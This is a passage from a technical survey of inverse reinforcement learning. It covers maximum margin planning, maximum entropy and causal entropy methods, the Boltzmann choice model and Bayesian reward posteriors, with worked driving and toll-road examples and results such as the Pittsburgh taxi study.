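A robot that has to cross new terrain needs a reward it can apply to a new map. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, choose one set of weights that makes each demonstrated route better than every alternative. The required margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. For a single demonstration, the problem is to

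minimize ½‖w‖² + Cζ,

subject to w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

Here μ_E holds the feature totals of the demonstrated route. L(π) measures how far a policy departs from that route, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The slack ζ is the amount by which the demonstration may fall short of the required margin, and C sets how heavily this shortfall is penalized. The term ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small, much as the bound R_max limited the rewards in Ng and Russell's linear program.

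The method starts with all the weights at zero. In each round, a planner finds the best route under the current weights plus a bonus of L for departing from the demonstration. The method then moves the weights towards the features of the demonstrated route and away from those of the planner's route. The bonus raises the scores of wrong routes, so if the demonstrated route still scores highest, it beats them by a margin once the bonus is removed. Any fast route planner can do the search.

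The method learned to follow roads in a new region after training on one path drawn on a satellite image. When trained on a different path, it learned to stay hidden among trees. For comparison, Ratliff and colleagues trained a program to predict the next step directly from nearby features. It was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor routes.

The method also has a guarantee about imitation rather than reward. If some fixed weights w* meet every margin in a series of n planning problems, a version that learns from one problem at a time has a total loss of at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so its average loss per problem shrinks towards zero as n grows.

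Often no such weights exist. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people behave imperfectly and that a planner's model leaves out some of what they respond to. In the Sunday outings, the driver's totals are the average of those for the quiet outing and the viewpoint. Averaging the constraints for these two outings cancels the weights, so ζ must be at least the average of the two values of L. If L is 1 for every alternative, ζ is at least 1 under any weights, and weights of zero achieve this minimum. Because these are also the smallest possible weights, the method returns them and learns nothing, even though her behaviour is optimal under weights of −2 and 3.

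A demonstration that no weights can explain may spoil what the method learns from the others. *Learning to Search* describes a path that swings widely around obstacles on uniform grass. A shorter path over the same grass always has a lower total cost, so the method keeps lowering the cost of grass. Eventually the planner fails to reproduce another demonstration that it could otherwise have matched. Rescaling the feature counts so that longer paths don't have more influence prevents this.

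Ziebart and colleagues compared methods for predicting routes on 7,403 trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The routes that maximum margin planning predicted shared 75.3% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Their own method, which matches the drivers' feature totals and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible over routes, reached 78.8%.

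### Acting where the guarantee does not apply

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for the transition probabilities and starting states of the demonstrations. If the roads change, the old recordings no longer show what totals the expert would accumulate, so the learner has nothing to match. It has to plan with a reward, and its last weights may be a bad choice. Suppose both of the learner's Sunday outings become impossible and it must choose between two new ones. One has totals of 2 for traffic and 5 for scenery, and the other has 6 for each. The last weights, 0.27 for traffic and 0.96 for scenery, give the busier outing the higher score, 7.4 to 5.4, but under weights of −2 and 3 the quieter one is better, 11 to 6.

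Choosing weights that fit the behaviour is safer, but many different weights usually fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three ways to act in a new environment. A learner can adopt any one reward compatible with the behaviour, which works well only if the guess is lucky. It can guard against the worst compatible reward, which may make it too cautious. Or it can minimize its average loss over the compatible rewards, which requires deciding how much each should count. Neither feature matching nor maximum margin planning gives the relative probabilities of the compatible rewards.

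In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) measured the effect of this omission. They gave a learner one demonstration of safe driving and had it rank three policies by how much reward each might lose. One policy avoided other cars and preferred the right lane, another ignored other cars, and a third tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe policy last. Collisions take up little time compared with driving in a lane, so the safe policy's preference for the right lane counted as the largest difference from the demonstration. A bound based on a probability distribution over rewards ranked all three correctly, because it also used the demonstrator's choices of action as evidence about the reward.

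The distribution also reduced the number of demonstrations needed to put a limit on the learner's loss. In random grid worlds, it gave a limit after one demonstration that an earlier bound based on feature totals would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee. The limit held in 98% of the worlds, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters drew the true rewards from the same distribution the learner assumed at the start.

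In another of their tests, a single demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The learner then had to reach the goal from a different starting square. The single most likely reward made red only slightly worse, so a policy based on it would cross red squares. A policy chosen to limit the loss across the plausible rewards avoided them, because red might have been much worse.

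## How probable is this behaviour under a given reward?

A learner that keeps a probability for every candidate reward updates those probabilities using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward is the true one. If experts never erred, a reward would either allow the behaviour or rule it out. In the two-state example, that assumption let a single odd choice among a hundred eliminate every informative reward. If errors are possible but improbable, the odd choice counts against a reward without eliminating it.

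A likelihood treats both random choices and responses to things the observer cannot see as noise. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues list these among the sources of uncertainty about behaviour.

### Choice at each action

Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann choice model, applied to each action separately. If the reward is R, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

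P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, b)), summing over all actions b available in s.

Q* is the Q-value under the best policy for R. The rationality parameter α expresses the observer's confidence that the expert picks good actions.

On an ordinary evening, the driver's Q-values were 6.3 for the motorway and 5.4 for the back road. Her choice probabilities depend only on α and the gap between these values, which is 0.9. She takes the motorway 50% of the time with α = 0, 71% with α = 1, and 94% with α = 3. For any α above zero, a larger gap would make her less likely to choose the worse road.

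The earlier roadworks example assumed that she would take the back road nine times in ten if her reward for a jam was −6, and one time in ten if it was −2. The Boltzmann model can produce such probabilities. During the roadworks, the back road is better than the motorway by 1.35 if the reward for a jam is −6, and worse by 1.17 if it is −2. With α = 1.75, the model gives a probability of 91% that she takes the back road in the first case and 11% in the second.

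Ramachandran and Amir calculate the probability of a whole record by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices. This assumes the expert follows one fixed policy and is not still learning or exploring. The record then indicates both the direction and the strength of a preference. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a record of 99 moves to B and one to A is most probable if R(B) exceeds R(A) by about 5.1, while a split of 51 to 49 is most probable if the difference is about 0.04.

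However, the split determines only the product of α and the difference. A careful agent with α = 10 and a difference of 0.51 would also go to B 99 times in 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual models set α to 1, and that estimating it requires a known reward for calibration. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that when the expert is imperfect, overestimating α is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a single poor choice then makes the true reward look very unlikely.

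### Why an exponential?

Many formulas would make better actions more probable. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one argument for the exponential. It proves that if we know only how far a person falls short of the best choice on average, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes nothing else about the person. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of α. The driver's average shortfall on ordinary evenings is 0.26 if α is 1 and 0.06 if α is 3.

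A second argument assumes that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the gap between their Q-values, whatever other actions are available. With three actions, the odds of the first over the second, multiplied by the odds of the second over the third, must equal the odds of the first over the third. Because the gaps add while the odds multiply, the odds must be an exponential function of the gap. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) builds on this step, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, but warns that the assumption fails when some actions are near-duplicates.

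*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an alternative, random-utility models, in which a person picks the best option after random noise is added to the value of each. Marketing researchers use these models widely, but the Boltzmann model remains the standard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that developers normally use the same Boltzmann formula, with α held fixed, when they train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

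### Choice among whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They kept Abbeel and Ng's goal of matching the expert's feature totals, but needed a way to choose among the many behaviours that match them. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver whose trips in one month add up to 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, in which it drives in circles for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

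They excluded such solutions with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had set out in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The principle selects the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature totals. Any other choice would favour some paths over others for reasons that are not in the data.

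Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a path ζ, and f̃ the average totals of the demonstrated paths. The problem is to

maximize −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers for the features w, one number per feature, and the multiplier for the last constraint μ. Setting the derivative for each P(ζ) to zero gives

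−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + μ = 0.

The logarithm of each path's probability is therefore w·f(ζ) plus a constant, which means that

P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all paths.

The multipliers work as reward weights, and w·f(ζ) is the path's total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The formula has no separate α, because doubling α would have the same effect as doubling all the weights.

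### Finding the weights

The weights that match the demonstrated features also make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The average log-probability of those paths is w·f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ | w) f(ζ).

The gradient of the log-probability is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the expected count for traffic is higher than the demonstrated one, the learner lowers the weight on traffic, and it stops adjusting the weights when all the counts match. The log-probability has only one peak, so the learner cannot get stuck on a lower one. The action model may have several peaks, because the optimal policy behind Q* changes with the weights.

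Suppose the driver has three possible Sunday outings. The quiet one has totals of 1.5 for traffic and 5 for scenery, the viewpoint has 4.5 and 7, and a drive through town has 5 and 4. Over 20 Sundays she takes the quiet outing nine times, the viewpoint nine times and the drive through town twice, so her averages are 3.2 and 5.8. With both weights at zero, the model gives each outing a probability of one third and expects totals of 3.67 and 5.33. The gradient is −0.47 for traffic and 0.47 for scenery.

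Repeated small steps lead to weights of −0.30 and 0.45, under which the outings have probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. Their ratio is −2 to 3, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did not recover in the earlier version of this example. If she had never driven through town, no finite weights would be best, because larger weights would always make the record more probable by making that outing less probable.

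A road network has far too many paths to list. The learner avoids listing them by making two passes over the states. The backward pass begins at the destination, where it sets Z to 1. For every other state it computes

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), summing over the actions a,

where r(s, a) is the reward for the road that action a takes and s′ is where that road leads. Z(s) is thus the combined weight of all paths from s to the destination, and each action's share of the sum is its probability. The forward pass starts with one visit to the origin and sends it onwards according to these probabilities, which gives the expected number of visits to every state. Multiplying the visits by the features and adding up gives the expected feature counts for the gradient. If the network has loops, the learner repeats the updates for a large fixed number of steps.

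### Three roads from A to B

The action model and the path model can disagree even when all routes are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three paths from A to B. Suppose path 3 is a direct road with a reward of −2. Paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch to a junction, with a reward of −1, and then follow separate roads to B, each with a reward of −1.

All three paths have a total reward of −2, so the path model gives each a probability of one third. In the backward pass, the junction has Z = 2e⁻¹ because two roads leave it. At A, the shared stretch therefore has a weight of 2e⁻² and the direct road has a weight of e⁻², so the driver takes the shared stretch with probability two thirds.

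The action model gives path 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. At A, the choice is between the direct road and the shared stretch. Q* counts only the best continuation from the junction, so having a second road there doesn't raise the value of the shared stretch. Both actions have a Q-value of −2 and therefore a probability of 50%, and paths 1 and 2 split the 50% for the shared stretch. On the way back, all three roads start at B, so the action model gives each a probability of one third.

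This effect, known as label bias in work on sequence models, can make a worse path the most probable. If path 3 had a reward of −2.3, the action model with α = 1 would give it a probability of 43%, against 29% for each of the better paths. The path model would give it 27% and the others 36% each.

The path model is not always right, however. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most people would count them as one route, and 50% for path 3 would be the better prediction. Pitis describes the same problem of near-duplicates for actions. The path model's prediction depends on how finely the map divides the roads.

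### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh taxi trips came from 25 drivers, who carried GPS recorders for 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Ziebart and colleagues cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded those that were too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

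The models represented each route by 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They learned one set of weights for all drivers, then predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end.

| Model | Average overlap with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
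| Action model, using its weights to find the best route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The path model beat the action model by only about one percentage point, though the difference was statistically significant. Most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning a reward, whichever likelihood was used. The path model also gave the recorded routes a higher average log-probability (−6.85 against −7.91), which matters for applications that estimate how likely a driver is to use a given street.

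The companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, added the time of day, traffic reports and separate features for individual roads, and trained on 80% of the trips. The overlap rose to 82.6%. The study also compared the learned reward with programs that predict a driver's next turn from past turns at the same junction. The best of these was right 86.2% of the time, against 93.2% for the learned reward. Predictions from the learned reward required no earlier trip to the same destination, but a program based on past turns became less accurate when the destination was specified more precisely. With the map divided into four million possible destinations, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, because hardly any past trips had ended in the same place.

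A much larger comparison found almost no difference in accuracy between the two likelihoods. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted both to car trips in nine metropolitan areas, with the reward as a weighted sum of road features. The action model predicted the exact route 45.24% of the time and the path model 45.21%. A hybrid that considered all paths for a limited number of steps, and only the best path beyond that, reached 45.52%. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way.

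### When the outcome is partly luck

A road map has certain outcomes, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. In other MDPs, the path depends on both the agent's choices and chance. For these, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the transitions along it:

P(ζ | w) ≈ exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w) × the product of T(s, a, s′) along the path.

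They presented this as an approximation that holds when randomness has little effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the formula can be very inaccurate.

During the roadworks, the motorway is clear on 30% of evenings and jammed on the other 70%. The discounted total from the office is 7.2 if the motorway is clear, 2.7 if it is jammed and 5.4 on the back road. The approximation gives the motorway a weight of 0.3e^7.2 + 0.7e^2.7, or about 412, and the back road a weight of e^5.4, or about 221. It therefore predicts that the driver takes the motorway 65% of the time, even though the motorway's Q-value is only 4.05 and the back road's is 5.4. It also implies that she drives on a clear motorway on 63% of all evenings, although the motorway is clear on only 30%.

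The formula treats chance outcomes as partly the driver's choice, so it can assign a high probability to an unlikely outcome if the reward is high enough. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the same error can make a model choose a shortcut with a 50% chance of disaster over a safe path.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the error by changing what the method maximizes. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen so far. The environment's own randomness no longer counts, and future events cannot influence earlier choices. Maximizing it under the same feature constraints gives

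P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)),

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V_soft(s′),

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)), summing over the actions a.

The approximation averaged the exponentials of the possible outcomes, which lets one good outcome dominate. The new recursion averages their values and then takes the exponential. In the roadworks example, the motorway has an average value of 4.05 and the alternative 5.4, so the recursion predicts the motorway 21% of the time. When every action has only one possible outcome, the recursion gives the same probabilities as the path model.

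The first line resembles the action model, but Q* assumes the agent will make no mistakes after the present action, whereas Q_soft assumes later choices will be just as noisy. The gradient is still the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, of all predictors that use only past information, this one has the smallest worst-case loss over the behaviours that match the features.

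The causal entropy method was tested on a simulated helicopter, using five demonstration flights in which a deliberately imperfect controller tried to hover. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made those flights optimal. The controller based on causal entropy had a lower true cost than the demonstrations.

### One reward and no measure of doubt

The maximum entropy methods give a distribution over behaviour, but only a single best-fitting reward rather than a distribution over rewards. In the Sunday example, the model gives each outing a probability but does not indicate how far the weights of −0.30 and 0.45 might be wrong. If the driver kept the same habits for 200 Sundays instead of 20, the method would return the same two numbers.

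The likelihood does reflect the difference. Weights of −0.2 and 0.3 make the record of 20 Sundays 77% as probable as the best weights do, so there is little reason to dismiss them. After 200 Sundays the figure is 7%. A method that keeps only the best weights loses this information. Gleave and Toyer point out that such methods have been easier to scale to large problems, while methods that keep the whole distribution had worked only in fairly simple environments. Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole distribution by multiplying the likelihood of each candidate reward by a prior probability.

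## Turning behaviour into a posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir use a four-state example to argue for a distribution over rewards. In state s1, the expert's action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. From the other states, the expert returns to s1. A high reward at s1 would explain this behaviour. So would a high reward at s2 alone, because each return to s1 gives the expert another 30% chance of reaching s2. The same is true of s3. A method that outputs a single reward has to pick one of these explanations, but a probability distribution can give weight to all three.

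### The posterior

For a reward R and a record O of states and actions, Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model for each action gives

The posterior over reward functions R, given observed behaviour O, is P(R | O) ∝ P(R) × exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …), where Zᵢ = Σ exp(αQ*(sᵢ, b)), summing over the actions b available in sᵢ.

The observer can update the prior from a few of the expert's recorded choices, without knowing the complete policy. If several experts have the same reward, the observer can combine their records by multiplying the likelihoods.

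Ramachandran and Amir's published formula is shorter, making the posterior proportional to exp(α ΣQ*) times the prior and absorbing everything else into a constant. However, each Zᵢ depends on the reward, so it cannot be absorbed into that constant. Without it, a reward could gain probability just by being high everywhere. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, adding 10 to the reward of both states raises every Q-value by 100. The agent's choice probabilities do not change, but the short formula multiplies that reward's weight by e¹⁰⁰ for every observation. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the same model with the denominators included.

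### One trip on a toll road

Suppose a driver can take a toll road or a free road. Let U be the toll road's value to her relative to the free road, net of the toll. An observer thinks U is either +2 or −1, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. Her trip involves one decision, so the Q-values are U for the toll road and 0 for the free road. The observer sees her take the toll road once and assumes α = 1.

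| | U = +2 | U = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of taking the toll road | e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 | e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1) = 0.269 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| Posterior | 0.766 | 0.234 |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the two products. One trip on the toll road moves the observer from even odds to 3.28 to 1 in favour of +2. Each further trip multiplies the odds by 3.28 again, so the probability of +2 would be 0.915 after two trips and 0.972 after three. If she took each road once, the probability of +2 would be 0.348, because taking the free road when the toll road is worth +2 is a bigger mistake than taking the toll road when it is worth −1. The short formula without denominators would have given 0.953 after the first trip instead of 0.766.

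The result also depends on α. With α = 3, the same trip gives +2 a probability of 0.955, and with α = 0 it gives no information. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore give α its own prior in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) and infer it together with the reward. If the observer thought α was equally likely to be 1 or 0, the trip's likelihoods under the two rewards would be 0.690 and 0.384, and the posterior probability of +2 would fall to 0.642. In their experiments, the agents acted suboptimally by their own preferences, and policies based on the inferred preferences served the agents' true preferences better than the agents' own policies did.

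### What each prior assumes

A prior for a larger MDP has to cover the rewards of all N states. Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating these rewards as independent when nothing else is known, and discuss several distributions for each state's reward r.

The uniform prior gives equal probability to every value between −R_max and R_max. It suits an observer who knows only the range.

The Gaussian and Laplacian priors suit problems in which most states have negligible rewards, because both peak at zero. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) and the Laplacian to exp(−|r|/2σ), so the Gaussian falls off faster at large rewards. With σ = 1, the Gaussian makes a reward of 2 in each of two states about 55 times as probable as a reward of 4 in one state and 0 in the other. The Laplacian makes the two cases equally probable, so it is the better choice if an observer expects a few large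 rewards among many zeros.

The Beta prior is for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. Its density is highest at the two ends of the reward range. A reward at 1% of the maximum is about five times as probable as one at 50%.

The Ising prior drops the assumption of independence. It takes its name from a model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms influence one another. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. Features such as whether the agent has a key or a door is locked describe each state, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The prior is proportional to

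exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum covers pairs of neighbours. A negative J makes it more probable that neighbours have rewards of the same sign, and H shifts all rewards up or down. On randomly generated games, this prior led to clearly more accurate rewards than the uniform or Gaussian prior did.

### The peak and the mean

Ramachandran and Amir state that, in their Bayesian model with a Laplacian prior, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The program's penalty corresponds to the log-prior, which is added to the log-likelihood to give the log-posterior. The log of the Laplacian prior is a constant minus Σ|R(s)|/2σ, which is Ng and Russell's penalty with λ = 1/2σ.

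The other half of the match is less exact. Ng and Russell's margin grows without limit as the rewards grow, but the Boltzmann log-likelihood levels off once the observed action is almost certain. In the two-state example, with one observation in each state, α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the linear program pushes the rewards to their bounds of −10 and 10. At the peak of the Boltzmann posterior, the rewards differ by only about 1.1. Choi and Kim get exact matches by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with exp(βf), where f is the older method's measure of fit. With this likelihood, Ng and Russell's algorithm for recordings and the maximum entropy method find the posterior's peak under a uniform prior, and a simplified version of maximum margin planning finds it under a Gaussian prior.

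A peak can be a poor summary of a posterior. Suppose the observer in the four-state example assigns probability 0.4 to the reward being at s1 and 0.3 to each of the other two explanations. The peak is at s1, although the reward is more likely to be somewhere else. Ramachandran and Amir expect posteriors over rewards to have several peaks, so they prefer the mean or the median.

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can mislead too, and give an example with five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, so with γ = 0.9 the agent should always try to move right. The learner knows the three middle rewards and sees the optimal action in every state. Its priors for the two end rewards are normal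 distributions centred on the true values, with a standard deviation of 1, cut off below 0 and above 1. The best policy for the posterior mean still chooses the return action in the leftmost state, while the best policy for the posterior's peak is correct in every state.

The cut-off explains most of this. The normal curves are so wide compared with the interval from 0 to 1 that the prior means are 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right, far from the centres of 0.1 and 1. Trying to move right is optimal everywhere only if the right-hand reward is at least about 3.9 times the left-hand one (assuming an agent that cannot move further stays where it is). Five observed actions are not enough to move the mean into that region. There is still a strong reason to use the mean when a learner has to act, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest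 expected loss over the posterior.

### Tests with imperfect experts

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They drew the rewards from Gaussian distributions and simulated two kinds of expert. The first learned by trial and error, but they stopped it before it reached the optimal policy. The second maximized its reward over a fixed number of future steps, slightly fewer than the task required.

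With a uniform prior, the posterior mean was substantially closer to the true reward than the reward recovered by Ng and Russell's algorithm, for both experts. The policy computed from the posterior mean also lost substantially less under the true reward. Part of the gain comes from the choice of experts, since Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal policy and neither expert had one. The short-sighted expert is the harder test for the Bayesian method, because its mistakes are systematic rather than random and so don't fit the Boltzmann model. The prior was also slightly wrong, because the true rewards were Gaussian.

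Ramachandran and Amir checked the spread of the posterior in a separate test. For an MDP with 16 states, they generated many rewards and kept those that led the expert to produce the same recorded behaviour. They plotted these rewards for two of the states, and the points formed a cloud very similar to a sample from the computed posterior.

### PolicyWalk

In the toll road example, the observer could list both candidate rewards and add up two products. With hundreds of states, that sum becomes an integral over hundreds of dimensions, which is too hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir instead sample rewards from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves among the candidates and visits each in proportion to its probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two candidates' probabilities, so the unknown total cancels.

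Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of possible reward functions with spacing δ:

1. Start from a random reward function on the grid and find its optimal policy by policy iteration.
2. Choose a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own action, the policy is no longer optimal. Update it by policy iteration, starting from the old policy.
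5. Divide the posterior weight of the new reward by that of the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new reward. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
6. Return to the second step.

The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean.

The toll road shows why the last rule gives the right proportions. The ratio of the posterior weights is 0.234/0.766, or 0.305. From U = −1, the chain always accepts a move to +2. From +2, it accepts a move to −1 30.5% of the time. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 1/1.305, or 76.6%, of its time at +2, which matches the posterior weight of +2.

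Each step needs Q* for the proposed reward because the likelihood depends on it, and Q* depends on the best policy for that reward. Changing one state's reward may alter the best action in distant states. PolicyWalk reduces the planning needed by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. While that policy stays optimal, the Q-values are linear in the rewards, so the program can update them without new planning. When the optimal policy changes, it usually changes only a little, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find the new one.

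### How long the chain has to run

Early samples depend on the starting point, so the chain must run until that effect is small. A chain mixes rapidly if the number of steps this takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk mixes to within an error ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps if the prior is uniform and R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

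The proof needs the second condition because a chain may get stuck at one peak if a deep valley separates it from another. With about as many observations as states, the logarithm of the posterior can dip by at most 2αN R_max/(1 − γ) between two peaks. The bound on the number of steps contains e raised to twice this maximum dip. If R_max is 1/N, N cancels and the exponential becomes a constant. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, that constant is still e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, although a real chain may need far fewer steps than the bound allows.

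Ramachandran and Amir say the condition is not really a restriction, because multiplying the final reward by a constant does not change the optimal policy. But if α stays fixed, shrinking the rewards also changes the posterior. Suppose the toll road's possible values are 0.02 and −0.01 instead of 2 and −1. The likelihoods are then 0.505 and 0.498, and the posterior probability of the higher value is 0.504 instead of 0.766. Multiplying the values by 100 afterwards restores 2 and −1 but leaves the probability at 0.504. Raising α to 100 would restore the probability, but it would also cancel the effect of the smaller rewards on the bound.

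The same thing happens in larger problems. With 1,000 states, R_max = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the Q-values of two actions can differ by at most 0.018. At α = 1, under the model, an expert with two options then chooses almost at random, whatever the reward. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling mainly when each choice has very little effect on the posterior, though PolicyWalk may still work well when behaviour is informative.

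### Searching for the peak

Finding the peak takes much less computation than exploring the whole posterior. Choi and Kim start from some reward and repeatedly move in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. This requires the slope of Q* with respect to the reward, which they proved exists for almost every reward. They also used Ng and Russell's optimality condition to avoid solving some forward problems. Each time the program solves one, it stores the policy and the inequalities that make it optimal. If a later reward satisfies those inequalities, the program reuses the policy. Reusing policies made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

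Choi and Kim tested the method on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, divided into regions, each with its own reward weight. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution and gave the learners ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The table compares the peak with the mean from Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, using the same likelihood. It gives the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's, so lower is better.

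| Grid and number of weights | Gaussian prior: mean, peak | Uniform prior: mean, peak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 2.21, 0.16 | 1.38, 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.54, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.50, 0.41 | 0.35, 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 0.90, 0.77 | 2.24, 1.34 |

Choi and Kim describe the peak as consistently better, which is true for the Gaussian prior, which generated the true weights. With the uniform prior, the peak led to a worse policy in one of the four cases, and its weights were further from the true ones in all four. A uniform prior does not penalise extreme rewards, so the peak can lie far from the true weights.

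In a second test, a car had to reach a goal on a racetrack with 3,150 states. An expert that liked high speeds took 20.4 steps on average. The policy based on the peak took 24.8 steps and the one based on the mean took 33.0. The mean put too much weight on speed relative to the goal, so the car spent longer driving fast around the track. When the expert preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered its policy.

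The search may stop at a local peak, because the posterior can have several. It also returns a single reward, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

### Approximating the posterior

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn doctors' preferences from hospital records. PolicyWalk could not do this because it needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. It would also have to solve thousands of forward problems, each of which can take hours with neural networks.

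They used variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimization. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means and variances, and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. It does so by maximizing

(average of log P(O | R) over rewards drawn from q) − (distance of q from the prior).

The first term is higher when the rewards explain the behaviour, and the second keeps q near the prior unless the evidence justifies a change. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

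The first term still requires Q* under every reward drawn from q. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, avoids this by training a single Q-function alongside q. At each recorded step, the Q-function implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A third term in the objective, weighted by λ, keeps these implied rewards probable under q. AVRIL therefore needs no planning and can learn entirely from stored records.

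The drawback is that a single Q-function cannot represent a distribution of rewards, because each reward has its own. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this step theoretically suspect. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL to train small language models on the outputs of larger ones, notes that the likelihood no longer depends directly on the reward, and only the third term links the two.

Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to daily records of intensive-care patients, in which doctors decided whether to use a ventilator and whether to give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted the doctors' decisions on unseen records more accurately than the alternatives. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody knows the doctors' true reward. In a small grid world where the true reward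 was known, AVRIL was most uncertain about squares the expert had not visited.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

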